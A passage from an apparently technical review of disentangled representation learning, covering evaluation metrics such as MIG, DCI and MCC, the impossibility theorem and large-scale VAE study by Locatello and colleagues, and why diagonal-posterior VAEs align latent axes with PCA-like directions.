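In the rotated code, x+y takes seven values and has an entropy of 2.66 bits. Once x is known, 2 bits of that entropy remain because y is still unknown, so x+y carries 0.66 bits about x. By symmetry, x+y also carries 0.66 bits about y, and x−y carries 0.66 bits about each factor. The four entries in the table are therefore equal, so every gap is zero, every share is one half, and all the scores built from the table are zero. The BetaVAE score is at chance only because x and y have the same range. If x ranged more widely than y, the differences would be larger with y fixed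 than with x fixed, and the classifier could use their size to tell which factor was fixed.

The code (x, x, y) stores x twice. The second copy reduces the gap for x to zero but leaves the gap for y unchanged, so MIG falls to 0.5. Each latent still encodes only one factor, so DCI disentanglement stays at 1. If the probe splits the importance of x evenly between the copies, completeness is 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37, for x and 1 for y, which averages to 0.68. If the probe uses only one copy, completeness is 1.

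The last code numbers the 16 combinations from 0 to 15 in one latent and leaves the other constant. It gets full marks on MIG, because one latent holds all the information about each factor, yet that latent mixes both factors. A probe such as a decision tree, for which the latent is equally important to both factors, gives a DCI disentanglement of 0. (Modularity here ignores the constant latent, for which the formula divides zero by zero.)

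MIG, SAP and completeness therefore measure whether each factor is encoded in a single latent, while modularity and DCI disentanglement measure whether each latent encodes a single factor. A code can have either property without the other. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) also treats MIG and SAP as measures of completeness.

Trained models show the same conflict. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares two models trained on coloured 3D shapes that look about equally disentangled by eye. A FactorVAE scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while a DIP-VAE-I scored 0.33 and 0.94. The DIP-VAE-I may have split single factors across several latents, as in the code (x, x, y). Such splitting could also explain DIP-VAE-I's high BetaVAE score and low SAP score in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

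Researchers disagree about whether a disentangled code needs completeness. Ridgeway and Mozer argued that it does not, giving the example of an object's orientation θ, which is better stored as (sin θ, cos θ) than as a single number because the pair keeps 359 degrees close to 1 degree. They also expected that a network allowed to store information redundantly would have more good solutions to find and get stuck less often. Eastwood and Williams kept completeness as a separate score, but accepted that a single latent with a normal prior cannot accurately capture a circular factor. Spreading a factor over several latents looks harmless for recombination, but sharing a latent between two factors is undesirable. *A Sober Look* likewise links applications in strong generalisation and abstract reasoning to DCI's notion of disentanglement, not to completeness.

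### Probes, estimates and sample sizes

The choice of probe can change a DCI comparison. Eastwood and Williams trained four models on images of a teapot that varied in azimuth, elevation and three colour values. They then scored the same codes with a lasso (a linear regression that favours few non-zero weights) and with a random forest:

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, forest |
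|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 6 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With a lasso probe, InfoGAN is clearly best on both disentanglement and prediction error. With a random forest, it scores only slightly higher than the beta-VAE on disentanglement and ranks third on prediction error. Part of the reason is that some latents encoded azimuth as curves resembling sines and cosines, which a linear probe fits poorly. The code (4x+y, 0) shows how the choice of probe alone can change the score. A linear probe on standardised values gives the first latent four times as much weight for x as for y, which raises DCI disentanglement from 0 to 0.28.

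Mutual information has to be estimated, and *A Sober Look* did this by sorting each latent into 20 bins. For one model of the 3D shapes, the most entangled pair of factors was azimuth and wall colour according to these estimates, but object colour and object size according to the importances from boosted trees. The paper recommends the DCI summary, ideally computed from both the mutual information and the tree importances. It also found that scores from 10,000 labelled examples were fairly stable when recomputed, but scores from 100 were much less stable, which is a problem for choosing a model with few labels.

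Modularity can also give a nearly useless latent a high score, because it depends only on ratios within a row. A latent with 0.02 bits about one factor and 0.01 bits about each of the others scores 0.75, and it counts as much in the average as a latent that carries a whole factor. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) attributes the instability of modularity and DCI disentanglement to this kind of normalisation. It adds that modularity overrates noisy latents because it is computed from the encoder's mean, without the noise. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) leaves modularity out of its main ranking of models because the metric's chance level is so high.

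### When the factors are not independent

Most of these scores also assume that the factors vary independently. Suppose that y copies x half of the time and otherwise takes a random value. Each factor then carries 0.45 bits of information about the other. The code (x, y) is as disentangled as before, but MIG drops from 1 to 0.77 because the latent for y now also carries information about x. A DCI probe can still predict each factor from its own latent alone, so DCI disentanglement can stay at 1.

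The problem is worse if one factor causes another. The interventional robustness score, a later measure, tests how much a latent changes when its own factor is held fixed and other factors vary. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) excludes this score for its simulated physical systems. In those systems, changing a cause must also change the latent for its effect, so a model that learned the physics correctly would score lower.

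Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested for such faults systematically. They built codes by formula instead of training them, so that any wrong score had to come from the measure. They mainly tested DCI disentanglement, the R² of a linear readout, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different latent to maximise the average correlation. MCC has become the usual measure in work on recovering true factors. Among 62 conference papers on that subject from 2020 to 2025, they counted 25 that used MCC, nine that used R², two that used DCI and none that used MIG.

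MCC can provably approach 1 for an entangled code as the factors become more correlated. For example, the code (2x+y, x+2y) has an MCC of 0.89 if x and y are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. A code that kept only one factor out of ten also got a perfect MCC, because MCC is computed only over the matched pairs.

Extra latents made some scores too high and others too low. The DCI disentanglement of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though the code was still mixed. MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as each factor was spread over more latents, despite the factors remaining fully recoverable. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report several measures and to score a random code of the same size as a baseline.

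### Two proposals from 2025 and 2026

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, dropped the requirement of one latent per factor. Each factor instead gets a set of latents, and ideally no latent belongs to two sets. They adapted the DCI scores to these sets, so a code that stores an angle as a sine and a cosine can count as fully modular. Their benchmark covers six datasets of video, audio and time series, in which several factors stay constant through a sequence and others change.

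The set of latents for each factor still has to be found, and earlier work often did this by hand. Barami and colleagues automated it in two ways. One trains a classifier for each factor and selects the latents that matter most to it. The other swaps some latents between two examples, decodes the results and uses a trained judge to identify which factors changed. For one existing model, automatic matching scored slightly higher than matching by hand, with 0.70 against 0.69 for swapping single factors and 0.71 against 0.67 for resampling them.

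The benchmark has ten measures. Four test whether swapping or resampling latents changes the intended factors and preserves the rest, and three check that constant factors stay constant throughout a generated video. These come closer to testing what recombination requires than a table of correlations does, because they test the decoder as well as the encoder. For videos without labels, a vision-language model can propose the factors and act as the judge, but part of the measurement error then comes from that model. The sets also consist of whole latents, so the rotated code (x+y, x−y) still fails.

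In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) tried to score disentanglement without known factors. They train the same VAE several times, usually ten. In each run they vary one latent at a time and record how much each output feature changes, which gives each latent a feature profile. Because the order of latents differs between runs, they match latents with similar profiles before averaging. Averaging reduces the influence of any unusually good or bad run.

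Their latent space separation index (LSSI) then measures how little the profiles overlap. If A_k is the averaged profile of latent k, the core of the index is

Σ |A_k − A_j| / Σ (A_k + A_j),

where both sums run over all features and all pairs of latents. Two further factors lower the index if the latents affect few of the features or if one latent dominates.

Lang and colleagues compared a version of LSSI with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on two synthetic tabular datasets with known factors. They describe the relationship as consistently monotonic, but their results contain exceptions. On the smaller dataset, for example, the beta-VAE had a lower LSSI than DIP-VAE-I (0.41 against 0.66) but a higher BetaVAE score (0.90 against 0.84).

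More fundamentally, LSSI assumes that separate factors affect separate features. That suits a table in which each factor determines its own columns, but in the blob images, horizontal and vertical movement change the same pixels. Averaged over blobs in all positions, the two profiles are almost identical, so the perfect code (x, y) would get an index close to zero. LSSI may help compare models of tabular data, but it cannot replace known factors for images.

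### Why large networks needed other tests

The scores from 2017 and 2018 suit a VAE with ten latents and five known factors. A layer of a large network has thousands of units, and researchers often lack a full list of the factors behind its inputs. The layer may also store a factor along a direction that matches no single unit. Scores that compare units one at a time would then be low even if every factor had its own orthogonal subspace, just as they are zero for (x+y, x−y). Eastwood and Williams had already noted that disentanglement and completeness lose their meaning if the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, while informativeness remains valid.

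A larger code is also more likely to match a factor by chance. With n samples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated unit is typically around 1/√n, but the best of m units will have a higher correlation. Joshi and colleagues estimate the MCC of a random code at roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is about 0.24 for 4,096 units and 300 samples. In their simulations, a random code with half as many latents as samples reached an MCC of 0.83.

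A linear readout avoids both problems. It is effectively DCI informativeness with a linear probe. It needs labels only for the factor of interest, and it can recover the same information after the code is rotated. In the same tests, its R² on held-out data stayed near zero for random codes of every size and did not depend on the correlation between factors, which made it the most reliable of the three main measures, but it dropped when the code stored factors in a strongly nonlinear form.

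But a readout shows only that the information is linearly available. The codes (x, y), (x+y, x−y) and the skewed (x, x+y) all get an R² of 1. One has to measure the angles between factor directions, as Lindsey and Issa did, to separate the skewed code from the other two. Their measure gives the first two codes a score of 1 and the skewed code 0.5. Shai and colleagues likewise looked for orthogonal subspaces in transformers.

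Measures of orthogonality also need a baseline. The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m in magnitude, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Two factors can therefore be nearly orthogonal in a large network even if training did nothing to make them so. A near-zero cosine is informative only if random or untrained codes of the same effective dimension give larger cosines.

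## The impossibility theorem and the 12,000-model study, 2018 to 2019

The beta-VAE and its variants learn from unlabelled images, and researchers use the known factors only to score the codes afterwards. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that, without further assumptions, unlabelled images alone cannot determine a disentangled code. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the existing methods work in practice.

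### The theorem

Suppose that independent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d at least 2, generate the images. Independence means that their joint density is a product, p(z) = ∏ p(z_i). The theorem states that for any such density there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of z onto itself, that meet two conditions:

- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

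Under the first condition, changing any one entry of z changes every entry of f(z), so the two codes are completely entangled with each other. Under the second, f(z) has the same distribution as z, so its entries are also independent.

Now let a decoder g turn z into images. A second decoder, ĝ(ẑ) = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)), undoes the mixing and then applies g, which gives the same image. If ẑ follows the same distribution as z, the two decoders produce the same distribution of images, so the images fit both equally well. An encoder that recovers z is disentangled if g describes the true process and entangled if ĝ does. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more images doesn't help.

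The simplest case has two independent standard normal variables and a rotation by an angle θ:

ẑ₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ, ẑ₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so ẑ has the same distribution as z for every θ. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, each entry of ẑ depends on both z₁ and z₂. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the rotated blob code, apart from scale and the order of the entries.

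A rotation usually does change the distribution of non-Gaussian variables, and independent component analysis relies on this. The proof avoids this obstacle with a nonlinear map:

1. Replace each z_i with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
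4. Undo step 2, then step 1, to return to the original distribution.

All the mixing happens in step 3, because the other steps treat each variable separately. For example, suppose two variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 is a rotation by 45 degrees. The point (0.9, 0.5) maps to (0.82, 0.82), and (0.9, 0.9) maps to (0.50, 0.97), so changing only the second variable changes both entries of the new code. A deep decoder can learn to undo such a map, so a non-Gaussian distribution no longer identifies the right code.

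Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as perhaps unsurprising. Its main novelty is that it explicitly constructs completely entangled alternatives.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and its only basis for comparing decoders is the images they produce. Training may still favour one decoder over another, for instance because it is easier to learn or gives a lower loss. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that disentangling needs two kinds of inductive bias. The method must favour particular solutions among those that fit equally well, and the data must be such that those solutions match the true factors.

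The theorem is compatible with the successes of the beta-VAE, but it implies that independent latents and a good fit to the data cannot fully explain them. Later work traced much of the VAE's preference for disentangled representations to the diagonal posterior. The theorem does not apply if the learner has extra information, such as which images share a factor.

### Twelve thousand models

To measure how well the existing biases work, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: the beta-VAE, FactorVAE, the beta-TCVAE, the two versions of DIP-VAE, and capacity annealing (which they call AnnealedVAE). They trained each on seven datasets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The resulting 12,600 models took the equivalent of about two and a half years of computing time on a single graphics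 processor.

Four of the datasets were dSprites and three variants of it, which had random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. The others showed cars (Cars3D), toys (SmallNORB) and coloured 3D shapes (Shapes3D). Every model used the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and evaluated each model with the BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, modularity and DCI disentanglement scores.

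They then used regression to see what predicted the scores. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance, and objective and strength together explained 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the seed, although some of it may be noise in the scores themselves. These averages hide large differences between datasets, as the table shows (each figure is a mean over the six scores):

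| Dataset | Explained by objective | Explained by objective and strength |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |

The objective therefore matters a good deal on some datasets. But a large share doesn't mean one method is generally better, since it can also arise when a single method fails badly. AnnealedVAE, for example, did poorly on Scream-dSprites. No method was consistently best across datasets and scores, and a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. This casts doubt on earlier comparisons that used only a few runs, or only the better half of their runs, as the beta-VAE's 99.2% did.

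The study varied only one setting per method, and some methods might have done better outside the chosen range. It also used a single architecture, although Chen and colleagues had found that changing the architecture could reverse the ranking of FactorVAE and the beta-VAE.

### Choosing a model without labels

If seeds matter this much, a user needs a way to recognise a good run. Disentanglement scores require labels, so Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to choose a model without them. They found no penalty strength that worked consistently. They also found no clear relationship between the scores and quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation.

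The remaining option was to find a good setting on a labelled dataset and reuse it elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a dataset, a score and a seed at random, and found the method and strength with the highest score. They then compared that setting, trained with another seed, with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the selected setting did at least as well:

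| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties counted as successes, so even a random choice would reach at least 50%. Changing both the dataset and the score therefore removed nearly all of the advantage. When neither changed, a setting chosen with full access to the labels still did worse than a random one in about one trial in five. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added a dataset of real images of a robotic arm and found similar figures, from 81.9% down to 52.7%.

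Hyperparameter settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but this is little help to someone with a truly new dataset. Even with a good setting, a researcher can't tell from the setting alone which runs succeeded.

### Independent samples, correlated means

Most of the six methods apply their penalties to sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise. But researchers normally use the encoder's means, without the noise, for scoring and later tasks.

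Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the codes and calculated its total correlation. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means. DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means, was the exception. DIP-VAE-II gave nearly uncorrelated means on some datasets but not on dSprites.

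A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose two latents have means with variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled latents then have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.09, so their correlation is 0.09. The total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means and 0.004 nats for the samples. A stronger penalty on information makes the latents noisier, so it can make the samples nearly independent while the means remain dependent. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) traces the gap to a bound that does not depend on how the means are distributed.

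### Do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues also used their thousands of models to check whether the scores rank models in the same order. All the scores except modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and its coloured and Scream versions, but only mildly correlated on the other datasets. The correlation was especially strong between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

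The second pairing is odd, since MIG measures completeness. *A Sober Look* examined it by applying the different formulas to the same table of latents and factors. MIG then agreed closely with SAP and DCI completeness, and less with DCI disentanglement, as their definitions suggest. Part of the original pattern therefore came from how each score estimates its table.

The trained models also rarely had codes with one of the two properties but not the other. They usually either matched latents and factors one to one or mixed several of each, and the scores tend to agree in both cases. The scores may therefore not agree on other networks, even though they agree on VAEs.

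### The sample-efficiency test

One common argument for disentangled codes was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict every factor from the encoder's means. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, with training sets of 10 to 10,000 examples. Their measure of efficiency was

accuracy with 100 labels ÷ accuracy with 10,000 labels.

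Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher efficiency. Boosted trees on Shapes3D were a partial exception, as they learnt more efficiently from codes with higher MIG and DCI disentanglement. Models with higher scores did tend to have higher accuracy on the dSprites datasets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the relationship was weak or absent elsewhere. Even where it appeared, it is hard to interpret, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the code contains.

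The ratio does not measure overall accuracy. A code that gives 20% accuracy with either number of labels scores a perfect 1, while one that rises from 60% to 90% with more labels scores 0.67. This explains why some AnnealedVAE models looked highly efficient on Scream-dSprites, where their accuracy was low throughout.

Locatello and colleagues also urged caution about the null result because their models did not reliably disentangle the factors, so better codes might give a different answer. They did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness. The result provides very little evidence about recombination, because the training and test images came from the same distribution and no combinations of factors were missing from training. The study did establish that the models then in use gave little support for the benefit most often claimed for these codes.

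### Replies and later selection methods

One reply was that a few labels are enough. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), which Locatello co-wrote, found that the existing scores could select good models using very few labelled images, even when the labels were imprecise. The smallest sets had 100 images, or 0.01% of dSprites according to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021). This works even though scores computed from so few examples are unstable, but it gives up the aim of learning without any labels.

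A DeepMind group that included several of the beta-VAE's creators looked for a way to keep that aim. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) also objected that existing scores assume one correct list of factors. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learns one description scores lower if the labels use the other, although both may be equally valid.

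Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that VAEs which disentangle a dataset learn the same code, apart from the order and signs of the latents, while entangled VAEs each mix the factors differently. It trains models with several seeds per setting and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it builds a table of similarities between one model's latents and the other's. In every row and column, it squares the largest entry and divides by the sum of the entries, then averages the results over the latents that carry information.

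If two models both learn (x, y), in either order, the score is 1. If one learns the code rotated by 45 degrees, all four correlations are 0.71 and the score is 0.5/1.41, or 0.35. But two models that both learn the same rotated code also score 1. UDR therefore measures agreement between models, which indicates disentangling only if the training method does not consistently favour an entangled code. UDR does not contradict the theorem, because it relies on the sort of bias that the theorem requires.

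Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, taking those for dSprites and Shapes3D from the 2019 study. Its rankings correlated with those of four supervised scores at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when it compared models across all settings. The supervised scores correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so UDR did almost as well as could be expected. It also predicted how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learnt a clustering task, with a correlation of 0.56. Agents using the best-ranked models needed about 66% fewer steps to reach 90% success than those using the worst-ranked. This is some evidence for the efficiency benefit that did not appear in the classifier test, though the models may have differed in more than disentanglement.

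Duan and colleagues acknowledged that UDR cannot find a single good model among bad ones, and that it often favours models that capture fewer factors. Locatello and colleagues accepted in 2020 that UDR might help to select stable settings, but still considered model selection without labels unsolved.

UDR also worked poorly outside VAEs. In *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) trained 76 versions of a modified InfoGAN on dSprites and found almost no correlation between UDR and the supervised scores. Their alternative, ModelCentrality, treats each model in turn as if its latents were the true factors. It generates images from that model, encodes them with another model and computes the FactorVAE score. It then selects the model with the highest average score against all the others.

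For the modified InfoGAN, the models selected by ModelCentrality had a MIG of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those selected by UDR. For FactorVAE, UDR's selections had the higher MIG, 0.40 compared with 0.37, although ModelCentrality did better on most other scores. Like UDR, ModelCentrality relies on agreement between models, so it would select an entangled code if most of the models shared one.

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, recorded how the decoder's activations changed over training and measured how much these histories differed between seeds, instead of comparing finished codes. With 25 seeds per setting, their rankings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with three supervised scores. They compared rankings only on dSprites. The method also gives each setting a single score, so it cannot identify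 the good runs within a setting.

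## Why variational autoencoders align their axes with factors, 2018 to 2026

Selection methods such as UDR work only because separate VAEs often learn the same axes, but the VAE's design gives no obvious reason why they should. With a standard normal prior, rotating the codes and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves the distribution of images unchanged, as in the simplest case of the impossibility theorem. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the VAE's bound on the likelihood is also unchanged if the noise rotates with the codes.

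With a diagonal posterior, the noise can't rotate with the code. Suppose the noise is wide along one latent axis and narrow along another, forming an upright ellipse. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would tilt the ellipse and correlate the noise in the two dimensions, which a diagonal posterior does not allow. Burgess and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that this restriction aligns the axes, and Rolínek and colleagues derived how. They call the alignment an "accident" in their title because researchers had probably adopted the diagonal posterior for convenience.

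### What the noise costs

Near the code of any one image, the decoder is roughly linear. Its Jacobian J has one column for each latent dimension, and column c_j records how every pixel changes when latent j moves slightly. Noise ε in the code therefore changes the image by about Jε. Since the noise in each latent is independent of the rest, the cross terms average out, and the noise adds an expected squared error of

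E‖Jε‖² = Σ ‖c_j‖² σ_j².

Less noise means a larger KL term. For latents that carry information, σ_j is usually far below 1, and the KL term then depends on the noise almost entirely through −Σ ln σ_j. A fixed KL budget therefore fixes the product of the σ_j. The cheapest code follows in two steps:

1. **Choose the noise levels.** A sum of positive terms with a fixed product is smallest when the terms are equal. Each σ_j should therefore be inversely proportional to the length of its column. The remaining cost depends only on the product of the column lengths.
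2. **Choose the rotation.** The columns are the edges of a box, whose volume stays the same when the latent space rotates. The product of the edge lengths is never less than the volume, and equals it only if the edges meet at right angles.

The noise therefore costs least when the columns of the decoder Jacobian are orthogonal.

The proof optimises the noise and the rotation directly at each image. A real network must fit one smooth code to all the images, so it may not be able to make the columns orthogonal everywhere. The low-noise assumption seems safe, though. In every experiment where Rolínek and colleagues checked it, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true one for at least the last 90% of training.

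### A decoder that stretches by 3 and 1

A linear decoder that maps the code (a, b) to (3a, b) stretches the latent space by 3 along the first axis and by 1 along the second, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Suppose the KL budget fixes σ₁σ₂ at 0.01.

| | Aligned code | Code rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of the Jacobian | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71) |
| Column lengths | 3 and 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
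| Product of the lengths | 3 | 5 |
| Best noise levels | 0.058 and 0.173 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Added squared error | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The aligned code needs fewer nats for the same error because it can put most of the noise in the latent that affects the image less. In the rotated code, both latents affect the image equally, so moving noise from one to the other doesn't help. The rotated code would need another ln(5/3) = 0.51 nats per image to reduce its error to 0.06. If the model could use correlated noise, it could rotate the noise to match the code, and the error would be 0.06 at every angle.

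Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes data by orthogonal directions, chosen in order of how much the data vary along them. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, proved that a simplified linear VAE has exactly the same axes as PCA if its latents have different noise levels. In a nonlinear decoder the columns change from image to image, so the axes tend to follow the directions in which nearby images vary most. Because this mechanism depends on pixel variance and not on statistical independence, it separates the generative factors only if they happen to lie along those directions.

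### Factors that matter equally

If both singular values are 1, the product of the column lengths is 1 at every angle, so the loss from noise is the same for every rotation. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training linear beta-VAEs on points from a flat square embedded in three dimensions, with one side stretched by different amounts. The middle column below shows how much a 45-degree rotation increases the loss from noise, calculated as in the example above.

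| Ratio of the sides | Extra cost when rotated | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

When the sides were equal, each restart found a different rotation. A difference of only a few per cent in the noise penalty was enough to determine the axes.

The blob is such a case, because its singular values for (x, y) are equal. In dSprites, the two position factors also change the image by nearly equal amounts. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, measured the average pixel error between images that differ in one factor. It was 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position and 0.025 for size. The noise argument therefore gives little reason to expect (x, y) rather than the rotated code, although trained models usually learn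 (x, y).

A likely explanation is that nonlinear networks can also warp the code. The KL term favours codes whose overall distribution matches the normal prior, but positions in these datasets are spread evenly over a square. The encoder can fix the mismatch by warping x and y separately, so that a latent step moves the blob further near the middle of its range than near the edge. When the blob is halfway across the range and nine tenths of the way up, a small step in the x latent moves it 2.3 times as far as the same step in the y latent. The singular values are then no longer equal, and rotating the code by 45 degrees would raise the reconstruction error from latent noise by 36%.

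Warping x+y and x−y separately doesn't work as well. When positions fill a square, these two quantities depend on each other, so their joint distribution can't match the prior. On this account, the noise and the data distribution together determine the axes.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, illustrate a similar point with a ball on a field. Its position can be given as (x, y) or as a distance and an angle, and the Jacobian has orthogonal columns in both cases. Independence distinguishes the two descriptions. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, only x and y are independent. On a circular field, by the same reasoning, distance and angle would be the independent pair.

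### Experiments without the diagonal posterior

Rolínek and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a beta-VAE with a full covariance matrix, which allows correlated noise. They measured how far each decoder was from having orthogonal columns, and scored disentanglement with a variant of MIG. The results on dSprites were:

| Model | Distance from orthogonality | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
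| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE with full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | not reported |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the beta-VAE's advantage, even though the prior and β were unchanged. Runs of the ordinary beta-VAE with more nearly orthogonal columns also tended to score higher. The columns were far from orthogonal even in the best case. On photographs of clothing, the VAE's distance from orthogonality was 1.36, compared with 2.11 for a random decoder.

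Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into a more flexible distribution. Mean DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. This suggests that independence between latents is not what produces disentangling. If it were, the flow should have raised the scores, because a flexible posterior can match the prior more closely. The full-covariance model is a cleaner control, since a flow changes more than the correlations in the noise, but the two experiments agree.

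They also trained flows directly as generative models on artificial data. The training objective for these models favours independent latents, but there is no encoder noise. The flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. When a penalty on non-orthogonal columns was added, they often recovered the factors almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that independence alone, which FactorVAE and the beta-TCVAE were designed to increase, does not align the axes.

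### Datasets altered to mislead a VAE

If a VAE follows local variation in the pixels, a small change to that variation should mislead it even when the factors stay the same. Zietlow and colleagues built such changes for dSprites and Shapes3D:

1. They trained several beta-VAEs on the original images and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled.
2. They trained another network to turn an image's true factor values into a faint pattern, which they added to the image. The pattern's purpose was to make images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
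3. They altered every image in this way and trained new models from scratch.

The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depended only on the factor values, so each image kept the same factors and the factors remained independent. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum strength. The table gives mean MIG over ten seeds.

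| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

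The altered images did not affect permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method that relies on factors changing gradually over time. SlowVAE also uses temporal information and has a proof that it can recover the factors, but its score on Shapes3D still fell by three quarters. Access to sequences is therefore not enough to explain why PCL was unaffected.

The Shapes3D result is convincing on this score because random noise did no harm. The dSprites result is weaker, since FactorVAE did worse with random noise than with the designed pattern. This may be because any noise hides factors that change few pixels, such as rotation. Other scores also show smaller effects. On Shapes3D, the beta-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.56.

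Zietlow and colleagues also found that entangled beta-VAEs trained on the original Shapes3D tended to mix wall colour and orientation in much the same way. The models encoded wall colour as an angle in the plane of two latents, and orientation as the distance from the centre. This is a problem for UDR, which assumes that entangled models differ from one another.

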